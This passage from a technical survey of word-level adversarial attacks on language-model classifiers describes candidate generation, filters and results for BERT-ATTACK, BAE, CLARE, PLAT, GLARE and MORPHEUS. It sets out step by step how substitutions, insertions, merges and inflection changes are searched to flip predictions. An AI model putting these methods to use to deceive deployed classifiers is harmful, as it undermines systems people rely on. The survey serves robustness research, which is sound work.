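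In *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack*, Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024) kept TextFooler's search method but removed all its filters and replaced its word vectors with 20 predictions from RoBERTa, a later masked language model of the same design as BERT. On AG News the success rate rose from 50.6% to 85.2%. Removing the filters must account for part of that increase, but it can't explain why the texts also became more fluent. Their perplexity was about three times that of the originals, compared with more than five times for the standard TextFooler. However, sentence similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.81, so the new substitutes fitted the sentence better but were further from the original in meaning.

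Zhan and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared sources of candidates on 500 texts at a time. Masked language models raised perplexity only slightly, while WordNet and TextFooler's vectors raised it much more. Texts with RoBERTa's substitutes sometimes had fewer grammar errors than the originals, according to an automatic checker. But TextFooler's vectors usually preserved sentence similarity better than BERT or RoBERTa did.

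### How many candidates to keep

A larger $K$ gives the program more words to try, including less likely ones. Li and colleagues report that the success rate rises with $K$ while sentence similarity drops by less than 2%. They conclude from the small drop that the additional candidates are all reasonable.

Testing more candidates requires more queries, though. When Zhan and colleagues raised the number of candidates from 10 to 50 in an attack on AG News and changed nothing else, the number of queries rose by 121% and the success rate by only 19%. The number of changed words fell by 15%, because having more candidates makes a single replacement more likely to have a large effect. The number of queries grows more slowly with a dictionary, which soon runs out of synonyms, than with a masked language model, which can rank its entire vocabulary. Zhan and colleagues recommend 20 candidates, well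 below BERT-ATTACK's 48.

Li and colleagues also tried dropping candidates that BERT scored low, instead of keeping a fixed number. On IMDB this reduced the average number of queries from 454 to 440, but the classifier's accuracy after the attack was a percentage point higher, at 12.4%. The low-scoring candidates evidently used few queries, and the attack needed a few of them to succeed.

### Antonyms and the filters

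*HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem of antonyms with "I [MASK] you", for which a masked language model may predict either "love" or "hate". Chiang and Lee's counts show that antonyms still appear when the original word is left visible.

Whether an antonym changes the correct label depends on the task. In sentiment classification, changing "a good film" to "a bad film" changes the correct label, so it can't produce an adversarial sample. In news classification, a report that shares fell belongs under business just as much as a report that shares rose, so an antonym can reverse the meaning without changing the label. In tasks that compare two sentences, such as MNLI, an antonym in either sentence can turn agreement into contradiction. Li and colleagues remove antonyms only in sentiment tasks, so some of their successes on MNLI may be texts whose correct label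 changed. Their human judges did agree with the original labels less often on the altered pairs.

The antonym filter uses the same kind of word vectors as TextFooler, in which antonyms are far apart, so a low cosine similarity can identify them. Chiang and Lee tested how well this similarity separates true synonyms from other candidates, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and, in their set-up, 0.5 for guessing. The area was 0.98 for antonyms and at least 0.90 for random words. It was only 0.63 for synonyms in the wrong sense, and 0.43 for other forms of the same word, which tend to be closer to the original than its true synonyms are. A filter based on these vectors would remove "hate" as a substitute for "love" but allow "loves", even where it is ungrammatical.

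Zhan and colleagues found that requiring substitutes to be closer to the original word in the vector space reduced the success rate and consistently increased the number of grammar errors.

The filter also needs a vector for both words, which rare words may not have. Many users of BERT-ATTACK may be running it with no antonym filter. OpenAttack, another toolkit, applies the filter only if the user turns it on, and TextAttack's settings for BERT-ATTACK do not include one. Researchers who use these versions may count more reversed meanings as successes than the original paper did, especially on reviews.

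A part-of-speech filter rejects substitutions such as a noun for an adjective. It can't remove antonyms or unrelated words that have the same part of speech as the original, so "hate" can still replace "love". BERT-ATTACK doesn't use this filter and relies on BERT to suggest grammatical words. BAE does use one, but in TextAttack's version of BAE the filter lets nouns and verbs replace each other, so it misses some grammatical errors.

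Zhan and colleagues found that requiring each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word made texts more fluent, as measured by perplexity, but reduced the success rate and, surprisingly, increased the number of grammar errors. The grammar result may be unreliable because they counted errors with LanguageTool, an open-source checker. When Chiang and Lee tested LanguageTool on news sentences in which they had put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into a wrong form, it reported an average of only 0.97 errors.

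The sentence-similarity threshold does not reliably catch changes in meaning, because the encoder gives too much weight to the words that stay the same. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in AG News items and computed the similarity within a 15-word window around the change. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even replacing them with random common words usually left the score above 0.80. Scores for whole texts were higher still, since most of the text is identical. Other encoders behaved similarly.

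At TextAttack's threshold of 0.2, this check will reject almost nothing. The original thresholds may have been stricter than they look. Li and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.63 for their altered AG News items, lower than Chiang and Lee obtained with random words, so the two groups probably computed the score differently. Either way, a small drop in similarity is weak evidence that substitutes are good, and it is the evidence Li and colleagues use for their conclusion about larger values of $K$.

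A substitute can also pass every filter and still read oddly. In one IMDB review, BERT-ATTACK changed "I highly recommend it" to "I inordinately recommend it", and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative. "Inordinately" is an adverb, is not an antonym of "highly", and leaves the rest of a long review unchanged. But it means "excessively", which changes what the reviewer said, though most readers would still take the review as positive.

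### Where researchers use it now

Liu and colleagues avoid antonyms by demoting the masked language model. They attack models that match images with captions, and for each word in a caption they first look for substitutes in the kind of word vectors that TextFooler uses, accepting any with a cosine similarity above 0.4. Only if the word has no vector do they turn to BERT-ATTACK's method, which then supplies ten candidates. In set notation, with $\mathbf{v}_x$ for the vector of word $x$ and $V$ for the set of words that have one, the candidates are

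$$C(x) = \begin{cases} \{x' \in V : \cos(\mathbf{v}_{x'}, \mathbf{v}_x) > 0.4\} & \text{if } x \in V, \\ \text{BERT's ten most probable words} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

They replace one word per caption, choosing the substitute that makes the caption least similar to its image according to a model they have full access to, and then alter the image. The attack succeeded less often when they left out the word vectors. They also attacked a model called ALBEF with BERT-ATTACK alone, which changes only the captions. This pushed the correct caption out of first place for 11.6% of images, compared with 99.8% for their complete method. Most of that gap must come from altering the images, so it is weak evidence about which source of words is better.

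Other recent attacks still take all their substitutes from the masked model. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) describes another attack on image and text together. The program alternates between altering the image and altering the text. To alter the text, it masks each token in turn to choose a position, uses BERT to predict words that fit there, and scores each word against the latest altered image.

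*Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025) applies the technique to models that combine texts with a network of links between them. The substitutes come from the masked language model in the target's own text encoder, which should make them match how the target represents words. The program scores each substitute by how uncertain it makes the target about both the altered text and its neighbours in the network, because changing one text can affect the predictions for those linked to it.

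Fluency is the usual reason for choosing a masked language model. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares ways of altering text to attack search systems, reward models (which score other language models' answers) and generative language models. Methods that use the target model's gradients to choose tokens tended to produce nonsense. Swaps guided by a masked language model were much more readable and still produced successful attacks.

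## Inserting and merging words through masked slots

The attacks described so far replace words one for one, so they can't make small edits such as adding "very" or cutting a redundant adjective. If none of a word's substitutes affects the classifier, the program has to move on to another word. *AdvExpander* (2020) argues that substitution alone cannot uncover all of a model's weaknesses. Its program instead adds modifiers, using linguistic rules to choose which parts of a sentence to expand and what kind of modifier to add, and a generative model to produce the wording.

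A masked language model can insert or merge words as easily as it replaces them, because it fills a mask wherever the program places one. Li, Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a news item about the resignation of "the government's cybersecurity chief". The table applies some of their model's suggestions to a shortened sentence.

| Operation | What the model has to fill | Possible result | Words |
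|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | the government's cybersecurity chief resigned | 5 |
| Replace | the government's (gap) chief resigned | the government's security chief resigned | 5 |
| Insert | the government's cybersecurity (gap) chief resigned | the government's cybersecurity program chief resigned | 6 |
| Merge | the government's (gap) resigned | the government's secretary resigned | 4 |

A merge replaces two neighbouring words with a single masked slot. If the model fills the slot with one of those two words, here "chief", the merge deletes the other. TextFooler can't change "cybersecurity" because the word is missing from its vocabulary.

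The new operations also enlarge the search. With 50 candidates per gap, a 20-word text has 1,000 possible single replacements. Inserting a word after each existing one adds another 1,000 options, and merging adjacent pairs adds 950. Together, the three operations can turn any text into any other, so only the constraints keep the result close to the original.

### BAE's four modes

BAE, the attack by Garg and Ramakrishnan, replaces and inserts words but doesn't merge them. It works down its importance ranking in one of four modes:

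- Replace: mask the word and fill the gap.
- Insert: keep the word and fill a new gap to its left or right.
- Either: replace the word or insert one beside it.
- Both: replace the word, then insert one beside the replacement.

BERT supplies the 50 most probable words for each gap. The program filters them much as BERT-ATTACK does, but also checks part of speech for replacements only. Unlike BERT-ATTACK, it runs BERT on the text as altered so far, so earlier changes affect later suggestions.

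Garg and Ramakrishnan demonstrate the modes on "This film offers many delights and surprises", which a BERT classifier correctly labelled positive. The replace mode changed "film" to "movie" and "many" to "enough". The insert mode produced "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and using both operations produced "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises". The classifier labelled all three altered sentences negative, even though the inserted words "lovely", "beautiful" and "pleasant" are positive.

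The next table shows the accuracy of BERT classifiers before and after each attack. The Amazon, Yelp and IMDB sets here contain single sentences averaging 10 to 18 words, not the long reviews used in most other experiments. MR contains short film reviews, MPQA has opinion phrases about three words long, Subj has subjective and objective sentences, and TREC has questions sorted by type.

| Test set | Texts | Before | TextFooler | Replace | Insert | Either | Both |
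|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100 | 96% | 30% | 36% | 20% | 11% | 14% |
| Yelp | 100 | 95% | 27% | 31% | 25% | 16% | 12% |
| IMDB | 100 | 85% | 32% | 46% | 31% | 22% | 16% |
| MR | 1,067 | 85.3% | 30.7% | 44.1% | 32.1% | 20.3% | 19.2% |
| MPQA | 1,060 | 90.7% | 36.2% | 43.9% | 33.5% | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| Subj | 1,000 | 97.0% | 69.5% | 77.2% | 74.6% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| TREC | 500 | 97.6% | 42.8% | 37.2% | 32.2% | 23.6% | 20.2% |

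On Yelp, accuracy fell from 95% to 31% with replacement alone and to 12% with both replacement and insertion, compared with 27% for TextFooler. The difference between 31% and 27% is only four sentences, so the larger sets are better evidence. On MR, replacement alone left BERT about 13 points more accurate than TextFooler did. Insertion alone beat replacement alone on all seven sets.

Garg and Ramakrishnan also counted how many texts required each operation. On MR, 24.3% of the test texts fooled BERT in the either mode but not with replacement alone, and 12.9% did so in the either mode but not with insertion alone. Neither operation was enough by itself for 5.7% of the texts, which needed a mixture of the two.

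The attacks make few edits, but these can be a large share of a short text. On TREC, the classifiers withstood most attacks that changed up to 20% of the words, and the attacks stopped improving at 40% to 50%. TREC questions average between seven and eight words, so 50% means three or four edits.

### How CLARE chooses an edit

CLARE can replace, insert or merge words at any position. Li and colleagues contrast it with BAE, which they say inserts words only beside replaced ones. That is true of BAE's "both" mode but not of its insert mode. A more important difference is that BAE chooses a position before generating candidate words for it, while CLARE compares finished edits.

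For each possible edit, let $\tilde{x}$ be the text with the gap and $\tilde{x}_z$ the text with word $z$ in the gap. CLARE's candidates are the words in the vocabulary $V$ that are probable enough in context and keep the text similar enough to the original:

$$Z = \{\, z \in V : p_{\text{MLM}}(z \mid \tilde{x}) > k, \;\; \mathrm{Sim}(x, \tilde{x}_z) > \ell \,\}.$$

Here $p_{\text{MLM}}$ is the masked language model's probability, and $k$ and $\ell$ are thresholds set by the tester. Higher thresholds give more fluent and more similar texts but make the attack fail more often. The program measures similarity within 15 words around the edit. From $Z$ it picks the word that gives the correct label $y$ the lowest probability under the target model:

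$$z^{*} = \underset{z \in Z}{\arg\min}\; p_F(y \mid \tilde{x}_z).$$

The program does this for all three operations at every position and keeps the most damaging operation at each. It then applies these edits, starting with the one that lowers the correct label's probability most, until the predicted label changes or it reaches a set limit. Allowing only one operation per position prevents chains of edits, such as merging "New York" into "Seattle" and then replacing "Seattle" with "Boston". The program merges words only within noun phrases, because Li and colleagues found that this gave more grammatical results.

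The published algorithm scores every edit on the original text, so neighbouring edits may not fit together. BERT-ATTACK has the same weakness. TextAttack's version avoids this by using plain greedy search, but that takes many more queries. With up to 50 candidates per operation, a 46-word news item could need almost 7,000 queries before the first change.

TextAttack's version also uses a different probability threshold for each operation. A replacement needs a probability above 0.0005 and a merge needs one above 0.005, but the threshold for insertions is zero. Any of the 50 highest-ranked words can therefore be inserted, however improbable, if it passes the similarity check at a threshold of 0.7.

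To compare the operations, Li and colleagues ran each one alone on 1,000 AG News items.

| Operations allowed | Success | Words changed | Perplexity | Added grammar errors | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 66.7% | 7.7% | 85.6 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Insert | 68.1% | 7.2% | 93.1 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Merge | 47.2% | 6.2% | 95.3 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| All three | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

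Insertion succeeded on only 14 more texts than replacement, too few to establish that it is stronger. Combining the operations raised success by 11 points over insertion alone while changing fewer words. Merging succeeded least often, partly because it works only on noun phrases. Insertion introduced more than twice as many grammar errors per text as replacement, which suggests that adding a word can disrupt a sentence even when all the original words remain.

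Nouns accounted for 64% of the replacements, and about 48% of the insertions went into noun phrases, probably because the topic of a news item depends heavily on its nouns.

Using replacement alone, CLARE succeeded slightly more often than BERT-ATTACK, at 66.7% compared with 63.4%. Li and colleagues attribute this to CLARE taking the new word into account when choosing a position. However, the two attacks also use different masked language models, which may explain some of the difference.

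### When the generator and the target are related

BAE's replace mode was weaker than TextFooler on six of the seven sets in the table. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest this is because the word-generating model and the attacked classifier both started from the same BERT parameters. A word to which BERT assigns a high probability in the gap may produce an internal representation close to the original's, so the fine-tuned classifier's output would hardly change.

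Their results on two older kinds of neural network, an LSTM and a convolutional network, seem to support this. Neither network is related to BERT, and the replace mode beat TextFooler against them in 13 of 14 comparisons. But both networks take as input the same kind of word vectors that TextFooler searches for synonyms. TextFooler's substitutes are close to the original words in this kind of vector space, so they change the networks' input very little. TextFooler may have had the same disadvantage against these networks that BAE had against BERT. The results fit the idea that an attack is weaker when its substitutes come from the target's own representation of language, but they don't establish which source of words is better.

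Li and colleagues tested the idea by changing CLARE's generator while keeping BERT as the target. With a distilled RoBERTa, a smaller model trained to imitate the full one, the attack succeeded on 79.1% of AG News items, changed 6.1% of the words and had a perplexity of 86.0. With BERT as the generator, it succeeded on 78.4% but changed 8.3% of the words, and perplexity was 95.2. The full-sized RoBERTa performed much like the distilled one but processed half as many texts per second.

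Like Garg and Ramakrishnan, Li and colleagues suspect that attacking a model with its own information is less efficient. RoBERTa may also simply be better at filling gaps. Attacking a RoBERTa classifier with both BERT and RoBERTa as generators would help separate these explanations, because BERT should be the better generator if its relatedness to the classifier is what matters. Relatedness can't weaken the attack very much, since BERT-ATTACK fools BERT on most texts with words that BERT suggests.

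### From words to phrases

A masked language model fills each gap with one vocabulary entry. To replace a phrase, the program must either set the number of words in advance or build the new phrase through several separate edits. Two attacks from 2022 use models that can fill a gap with text of varying length.

Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, present an attack called PLAT. It first uses a parser to divide a sentence into nested grammatical phrases. It collects noun phrases, verb phrases and others up to a maximum depth of nesting, then ranks them by how far masking each whole phrase lowers the correct label's probability. Starting with the most important, it removes a phrase and uses BART, a language model trained to restore missing stretches of text, to generate 5,000 replacements, which can be up to three tokens longer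 than the original. In a restaurant review, for example, PLAT may change a steak that "was prepared very well" to one that "was excellent" or "was fresh and delicious".

PLAT doesn't use a sentence-similarity threshold. Instead, a filter checks whether a new phrase suits the original class better than any other class. Lei and colleagues fine-tune RoBERTa on labelled texts, with the label placed before each text, so that its predictions depend on the class. For a phrase $b$ made up of tokens $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the likelihood under class $c$ and the ratio for the original label $y$ are

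$$L_c(b) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} p(z_k \mid \text{rest of the text}, c), \qquad R(b) = \frac{L_y(b)}{\max_{c \neq y} L_c(b)}.$$

PLAT rejects phrases with a ratio below 1. If "fresh and delicious" had a likelihood of 0.02 among positive reviews and 0.005 among negative ones (invented numbers), its ratio would be 4, so it could replace a phrase in a positive review. Both likelihoods are for the same phrase, so a long phrase isn't penalised for its length. Of the phrases that pass, PLAT picks the one for which the target model gives the correct label the lowest probability. It repeats the process for up to 11 phrases.

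The table compares PLAT with CLARE on 1,000 texts per task. Edit distance is the number of word edits divided by the length of the text. The QNLI task is to decide whether a passage answers a question.

| Test set | PLAT: success | Edit distance | Perplexity | CLARE: success | Edit distance | Perplexity | Original perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 98.4% | 0.17 | 56.8 | 97.3% | 0.07 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
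| AG News | 95.7% | 0.34 | 80.3 | 68.0% | 0.09 | 97.2 | 62.8 |
| MNLI | 96.6% | 0.20 | 62.1 | 86.2% | 0.10 | 82.7 | 60.9 |
| QNLI | 92.4% | 0.25 | 51.3 | 82.6% | 0.15 | 75.9 | 46.0 |

PLAT succeeded more often than CLARE and produced more fluent texts, but it edited far more of each text. On AG News, its success rate was nearly 28 points higher and its edit distance was almost four times CLARE's. When Lei and colleagues had PLAT use single-word replacements from TextFooler instead of phrases, success on Yelp dropped only from 98.4% to 97.7%, while perplexity rose from 56.8 to 92.8, so the main benefit of the phrase-based version on reviews was fluency. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using phrases, because the change also replaced BART's suggestions with synonyms from word vectors.

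The search requires a query for every phrase that passes the filter, so a single position can take up to 5,000 queries. Success levelled off at about 500 candidates, although using more reduced the number of edits.

Human judges found that 77.1% of 100 successful PLAT samples on Yelp kept the original sentiment, compared with 49.8% for CLARE. Only 39.8% kept the original meaning. In one review, PLAT changed "I love this place" to "I can't recommend Aptopia enough", which is still praise but adds a name. CLARE changed the same sentence to "I hate this place", which reversed the sentiment.

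*GLARE* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses GPT-2 instead of BART, fine-tuned to fill gaps given the text on both sides. The program ranks every stretch of up to three consecutive tokens by the effect of masking it. It then replaces the highest-ranked stretches with text up to three tokens shorter or longer, preferring text to which GPT-2 assigns the highest probability.

GLARE succeeded on 92.1% of Yelp reviews, 79.0% of AG News items, 84.2% of MNLI pairs and 79.6% of QNLI pairs. Chi and colleagues write that this is 10.1 points better than CLARE, but their table doesn't support this. GLARE's success rate averages 83.7% across the four datasets, compared with 84.1% for CLARE, and is higher only on Yelp. GLARE also changed 57% of the words on Yelp and 70% on AG News, so many of its results are closer to rewrites than small alterations.

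A version limited to single words did better than CLARE on sentence pairs. It succeeded on 92.9% of MNLI pairs and changed 6.2% of the words, while CLARE succeeded on 88.1% and changed 7.5%. The single-word version's figures for AG News are unusable because they, like most of its figures for Yelp, are identical to those the CLARE paper gives for TextFooler, probably because of a copying error. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the text under attack didn't seem to help, since a GPT-2 fine-tuned on short stories succeeded more often on both MNLI and QNLI.

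### Whether an insertion leaves the claim intact

Inserting words can change a sentence's meaning even though every original word remains. *TextFlint* (2021), a toolkit for testing language models, inserts adverbs before verbs without checking the sentence's structure or meaning, on the assumption that insertion is safer than replacement. It also inserts whole clauses, turning "He loves NLP" into "He, who was born in China, loves NLP". The result is grammatical, but it adds a claim about the man's birthplace.

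Sentence-similarity scores seem to favour insertion too. BAE's altered Yelp sentences averaged 0.936 with insertion and 0.856 with replacement, which Garg and Ramakrishnan attribute to insertion keeping all the original words in order. But Chiang and Lee found that the encoders behind these scores give too much weight to unchanged words, so insertion should score high whatever the new word means. Adding insertions to BAE's replacements raised the similarity score, but human judges agreed with the original label less often.

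In *Most babies are little and most problems are huge*, Pavlick and Callison-Burch (2016) studied how adding an adjective affects a claim. They inserted common adjectives into sentences from news, fiction, online forums and image captions, and asked people whether the new sentence followed from the old one. They kept 5,560 sentence pairs on which the judges largely agreed. Some adjectives added nothing, such as "deadly" before an attack that killed at least 12 civilians. In forum posts, 36% of the adjective-noun pairs were equivalent to the noun alone. Other adjectives narrowed the claim or contradicted it, and the same adjective could have different effects with different nouns. Someone who has a baby usually has a little baby, but someone who has control does not have little control.

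Those adjectives were the ones that most often accompany each noun. An attack instead tries many words and keeps the one that most lowers the correct label's probability, so it may be more likely to pick a word that changes the claim. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, CLARE added "Mall" to the name of a New York clothing store, and the classifier changed its answer from company to building. CLARE kept every original word, but "building" is a reasonable answer for something called a mall.

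Inserting a word after a negation can also change a sentence's meaning. In one MNLI pair, the first sentence describes a woman who snaps her fingers and says a word, "but nothing happened", and the second mentions her frustration that the spell didn't work. CLARE inserted "unexpected" after "nothing", and the classifier's answer changed from neutral to contradiction. The new wording allows for something expected to have happened, perhaps a successful spell, so the classifier's answer is no longer clearly wrong.

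A qualifier can also weaken a claim without changing the correct label. A Yelp reviewer complained that the food had "really plummeted" in quality, and Lei and colleagues' program changed this to "also somewhat plummeted". The classifier then labelled the review positive. The complaint is milder, but the reviewer still calls the chowder watery and gross, so the positive label is wrong.

Merging carries the opposite risk of removing a qualifier that the claim depends on. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) notes that "The alleged thief was arrested" does not imply "The thief was arrested". Removing "alleged" turns an accusation into a statement of guilt. On AG News, 31% of CLARE's merges combined an adjective with a noun.

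## Changing the inflections of words

Inflection changes a word's form to mark tense, number, person or degree, as in "return" and "returned", "team" and "teams" or "tall" and "taller". Attacks that replace whole words sometimes change the inflection by accident, as TextFooler did with "testify". The MORPHEUS attack deliberately changes inflections and nothing else.

In *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations*, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) designed MORPHEUS to expose models that serve some speakers worse than others. About two-thirds of English speakers, more than 700 million people, speak it as a second language, and many of them vary their inflections. Some dialects also have their own forms. A speaker of African American Vernacular English may say "The folks was there", and a speaker of Colloquial Singapore English "It look very cheap".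 People usually understand such sentences easily. If a model handles them badly, these speakers get more wrong answers and worse translations than others. Most word-replacement attacks are designed to keep the altered text grammatical, but MORPHEUS isn't, because it tests models on non-standard grammar.

### From the original question to the altered one

MORPHEUS looks for the altered text $x'$ that gives the target model $f$ the highest loss $L$ for the correct answer $y$:

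$$x' = \underset{x_c}{\arg\max}\; L(y, f(x_c)).$$

Here $x_c$ is any version of the original text with changed inflections. The loss rises as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The program searches as follows:

1. Tag each word with its part of speech and go to the first noun, verb or adjective.
2. Reduce that word to its base form and generate its other forms with a dictionary and a set of rules.
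3. Keep only forms with the same broad part of speech. In "There's a jumping duck", the program may try "ducks" as a noun but not "ducked".
4. Put each form into the text, query the target model, and keep the form that raises the loss most. If none raises it, leave the word alone.
5. Move to the next noun, verb or adjective with the earlier changes in place, and stop as soon as the model's answer scores zero.
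6. If the model still scores above zero at the end of the text, repeat the search on the reversed text, in case an early change has ruled out a better combination.

One of Tan and colleagues' examples is the question "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?", which a question-answering model correctly answered with "2018". The table lists the forms that English grammar allows for each word, treating "suspended" as a verb.

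| Word | Other forms | Form in the altered question |
|---|---|---|
| is | be, am, are, was, were, been, being | are |
| suspended | suspend, suspends, suspending | suspended |
| team | teams | team |
| scheduled | schedule, schedules, scheduling | schedule |
| return | returns, returned, returning | returned |

The altered question is "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", and the model replied that the passage contained no answer.

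The five words have only 17 alternative forms between them, so one pass through the question takes at most 18 queries, including one for the original. Combining the forms in every possible way gives $8 \times 4 \times 2 \times 4 \times 4 = 1{,}024$ versions. With BERT-ATTACK's 48 candidates per word, the same five words would have 240 candidates and about 282 million versions. Most English words have fewer than five forms, so MORPHEUS can test every form without first ranking the words by importance. However, it has no other substitutes to try when none of a word's forms affects the model.

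Tan and colleagues also tried choosing each word's form separately on the original text and then combining the choices, which would let the program process all the words at once. This was weaker than the word-by-word search. Against SpanBERT, a relative of BERT trained to predict stretches of text, it lowered the score on answerable questions from 88.52 to 74.38, while the word-by-word search lowered it to 69.47. BERT-ATTACK and CLARE share this weakness.

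The program needs the target model's output scores to calculate the loss. If these are unavailable, it can use a measure of output quality instead, as long as the measure changes gradually. A measure that stays at its maximum for most altered texts and then drops suddenly can't guide the search, just as a label without scores can't guide the ranking of words.

### Results on question answering and translation

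Tan and colleagues originally tested MORPHEUS on question answering and translation, not sentence classification. For question answering, they used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Every question in version 1.1 has an answer in its passage, while version 2.0 adds 50,000 questions that have none. They scored the model by F1, which measures the word overlap between its answer and the correct one. As a baseline, they gave each noun, verb and adjective a random inflection.

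The table shows F1 on the answerable questions of SQuAD 2.0. BiDAF is an older neural network, here with fixed word vectors.

| Model | Trained on | Original | Random inflections | MORPHEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | SQuAD 1.1 | 78.67 | 74.00 | 53.94 |
| BERT | SQuAD 1.1 | 93.14 | 90.90 | 82.79 |
| SpanBERT | SQuAD 1.1 | 91.88 | 91.61 | 82.86 |
| BERT | SQuAD 2.0 | 81.19 | 74.13 | 57.47 |
| SpanBERT | SQuAD 2.0 | 88.52 | 84.88 | 69.47 |

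For BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0, random inflections lowered the score by 7 points and MORPHEUS lowered it by 24. Most of the drop under MORPHEUS therefore came from its search over inflections, not from non-standard inflection itself. Random inflections hardly changed the score of SpanBERT trained on SQuAD 1.1.

The training questions mattered more than the choice between BERT and SpanBERT. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 had learned to reply "no answer" to some questions, and Tan and colleagues found that wrong inflections biased them towards this reply, as in the example of the suspended team. BERT's score fell less on the full set of questions, from 81.52 to 67.24, probably because "no answer" is the correct reply to unanswerable questions.

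For English-to-French translation, the researchers set MORPHEUS to lower the BLEU score, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. A large Transformer model's score fell from 43.16 to 30.41 with random inflections and to 20.57 with MORPHEUS. (The paper gives the second drop as 56.25%, but its scores give 52.3%.) The drop from random inflections was more than half as large as the drop from MORPHEUS. BLEU may exaggerate the damage, because a model that faithfully translates "child" as singular loses points if the reference was translated from the original word "children".

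Other failures were real. When "struck" became "strikes" and "Fox News" became "Foxes News" in a report about an air strike in Syria, the translation model produced a sentence about Nicolas Sarkozy visiting the Congo. Altered inflections also made it return the English text untranslated for 1.4% of the test sentences.

Samples made for one question-answering model also lowered the scores of others. BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 72.21 on samples made for BiDAF and 70.05 on samples made for SpanBERT trained on SQuAD 1.1. Its score of 74.13 on random inflections is a more useful baseline than its original score of 81.19, which Tan and colleagues use. The transferred samples lowered the score only 2 to 4 points more than random inflections did, so much of the search's gain was specific to the model it had queried. However, the transferred samples probably contained fewer changes than the random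 ones, which would make each change more harmful.

### Results on sentence classifiers

Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) ran MORPHEUS against BERT on MNLI, the sentence-pair classification task, in *Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard Englishes with Base-Inflection Encoding*, which presents a defence that encodes base forms and inflections separately. The attack reduced accuracy from 83.44% to 58.70%, a success rate of about 30%. On the same task, BERT-ATTACK succeeded 86% or 91% of the time, depending on which sentence it altered. The test sets and settings differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that changing inflections is a much weaker attack, as one would expect with so few options per word.

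The way BERT splits text helps explain why inflection matters. Its vocabulary has separate entries for "danced" and "dancing", and for "took" and "kept". An entry's number doesn't show whether the word is a form of "dance" or in the past tense, so BERT has to learn these relations from its training text. Changing a word's ending can therefore replace its token with one that has nothing in common with it as input. The proportions of plural nouns and "-ing" forms in MORPHEUS's samples against SpanBERT differed noticeably from those in the original questions. Tan and colleagues suspect that the attack finds contexts where such forms were rare in training.

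Yin, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, started from mistakes that people had made. They used about 59,800 corrected sentences from essays by students at the National University of Singapore and reproduced eight common types of error in the test sets of several tasks. Three of the types concern inflection:

- noun number: a singular for a plural or the reverse
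- subject-verb agreement: "he grow" for "he grows"
- verb form: "after he growing up" for "after he grows up"

The other five were wrong articles, prepositions, linking words, word choice and word order.

They inserted the errors in two ways. For an average case, the program drew error types at the frequencies found in the essays and put them in random plausible positions. For a worst case, it searched for the errors that did the most damage, using the greedy, beam and genetic methods described earlier. It could change at most 15% of the words.

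The table gives success rates. The task in MRPC is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews. Yin and colleagues did not run the genetic search on the two larger sets.

| Task | BERT: random | BERT: greedy | BERT: genetic | RoBERTa: random | RoBERTa: greedy | RoBERTa: genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 3.7% | 31.3% | 59.0% | 3.0% | 20.5% | 38.9% |
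| MNLI | 6.6% | 28.8% | – | 5.7% | 20.7% | – |
| QNLI | 2.3% | 25.4% | – | 1.9% | 19.8% | – |
| SST-2 | 4.7% | 33.5% | 58.5% | 3.5% | 31.1% | 56.4% |

Greedy search changed about 7% to 10% of words, compared with 13% to 15% for random errors, but it overturned four to eleven times as many of BERT's answers. The random version contains more errors than the students' essays, in which about 6% of the words in a sentence were wrong.

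These rates cover all eight error types, so they don't show how often inflection alone would succeed, but Yin and colleagues counted the errors in the successful greedy attacks. Against BERT on MNLI, the program used 1,129 wrong word choices, 538 agreement errors, 231 wrong verb forms and 128 wrong noun numbers. The three inflectional types made up about a third of all errors. Agreement errors were surprisingly effective, given that the program could choose from ten synonyms for a word but had only one alternative form for each present-tense verb. Noun number errors did much less harm, although they and agreement errors both usually just add or remove an "-s".

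BERT's answers changed even though its internal vectors contained good evidence of the errors. Yin and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these vectors to detect whether a sentence contained an error. Averaged across error types, accuracy was 87.8% with vectors from BERT's best layer and 64.7% with its initial vectors, which don't take context into account.

### When tense or number decides the label

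Tan and colleagues argue that changing an inflection preserves a word's general meaning because the root stays the same, but the meaning of the sentence can still change. For example, "Anna worked in Paris until 2010, then moved to Rome" implies "Anna worked in Paris" but contradicts "Anna works in Paris." Changing a noun from singular to plural can also matter. A report that one judge on a panel resigned doesn't support the claim that the judges resigned. Texts whose meaning changes in this way are not adversarial samples.

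How often this happens depends on the task. In a review, "skip the films" is as negative as "skip the film", and changing the tense of a business report doesn't change its topic. As with antonyms, the risk is greatest in tasks that compare two sentences. In question answering, a change of tense may turn a question about a future event into one about a past event. Crowd workers rated most of MORPHEUS's samples as likely to keep their meaning, but the samples came from question answering and translation.

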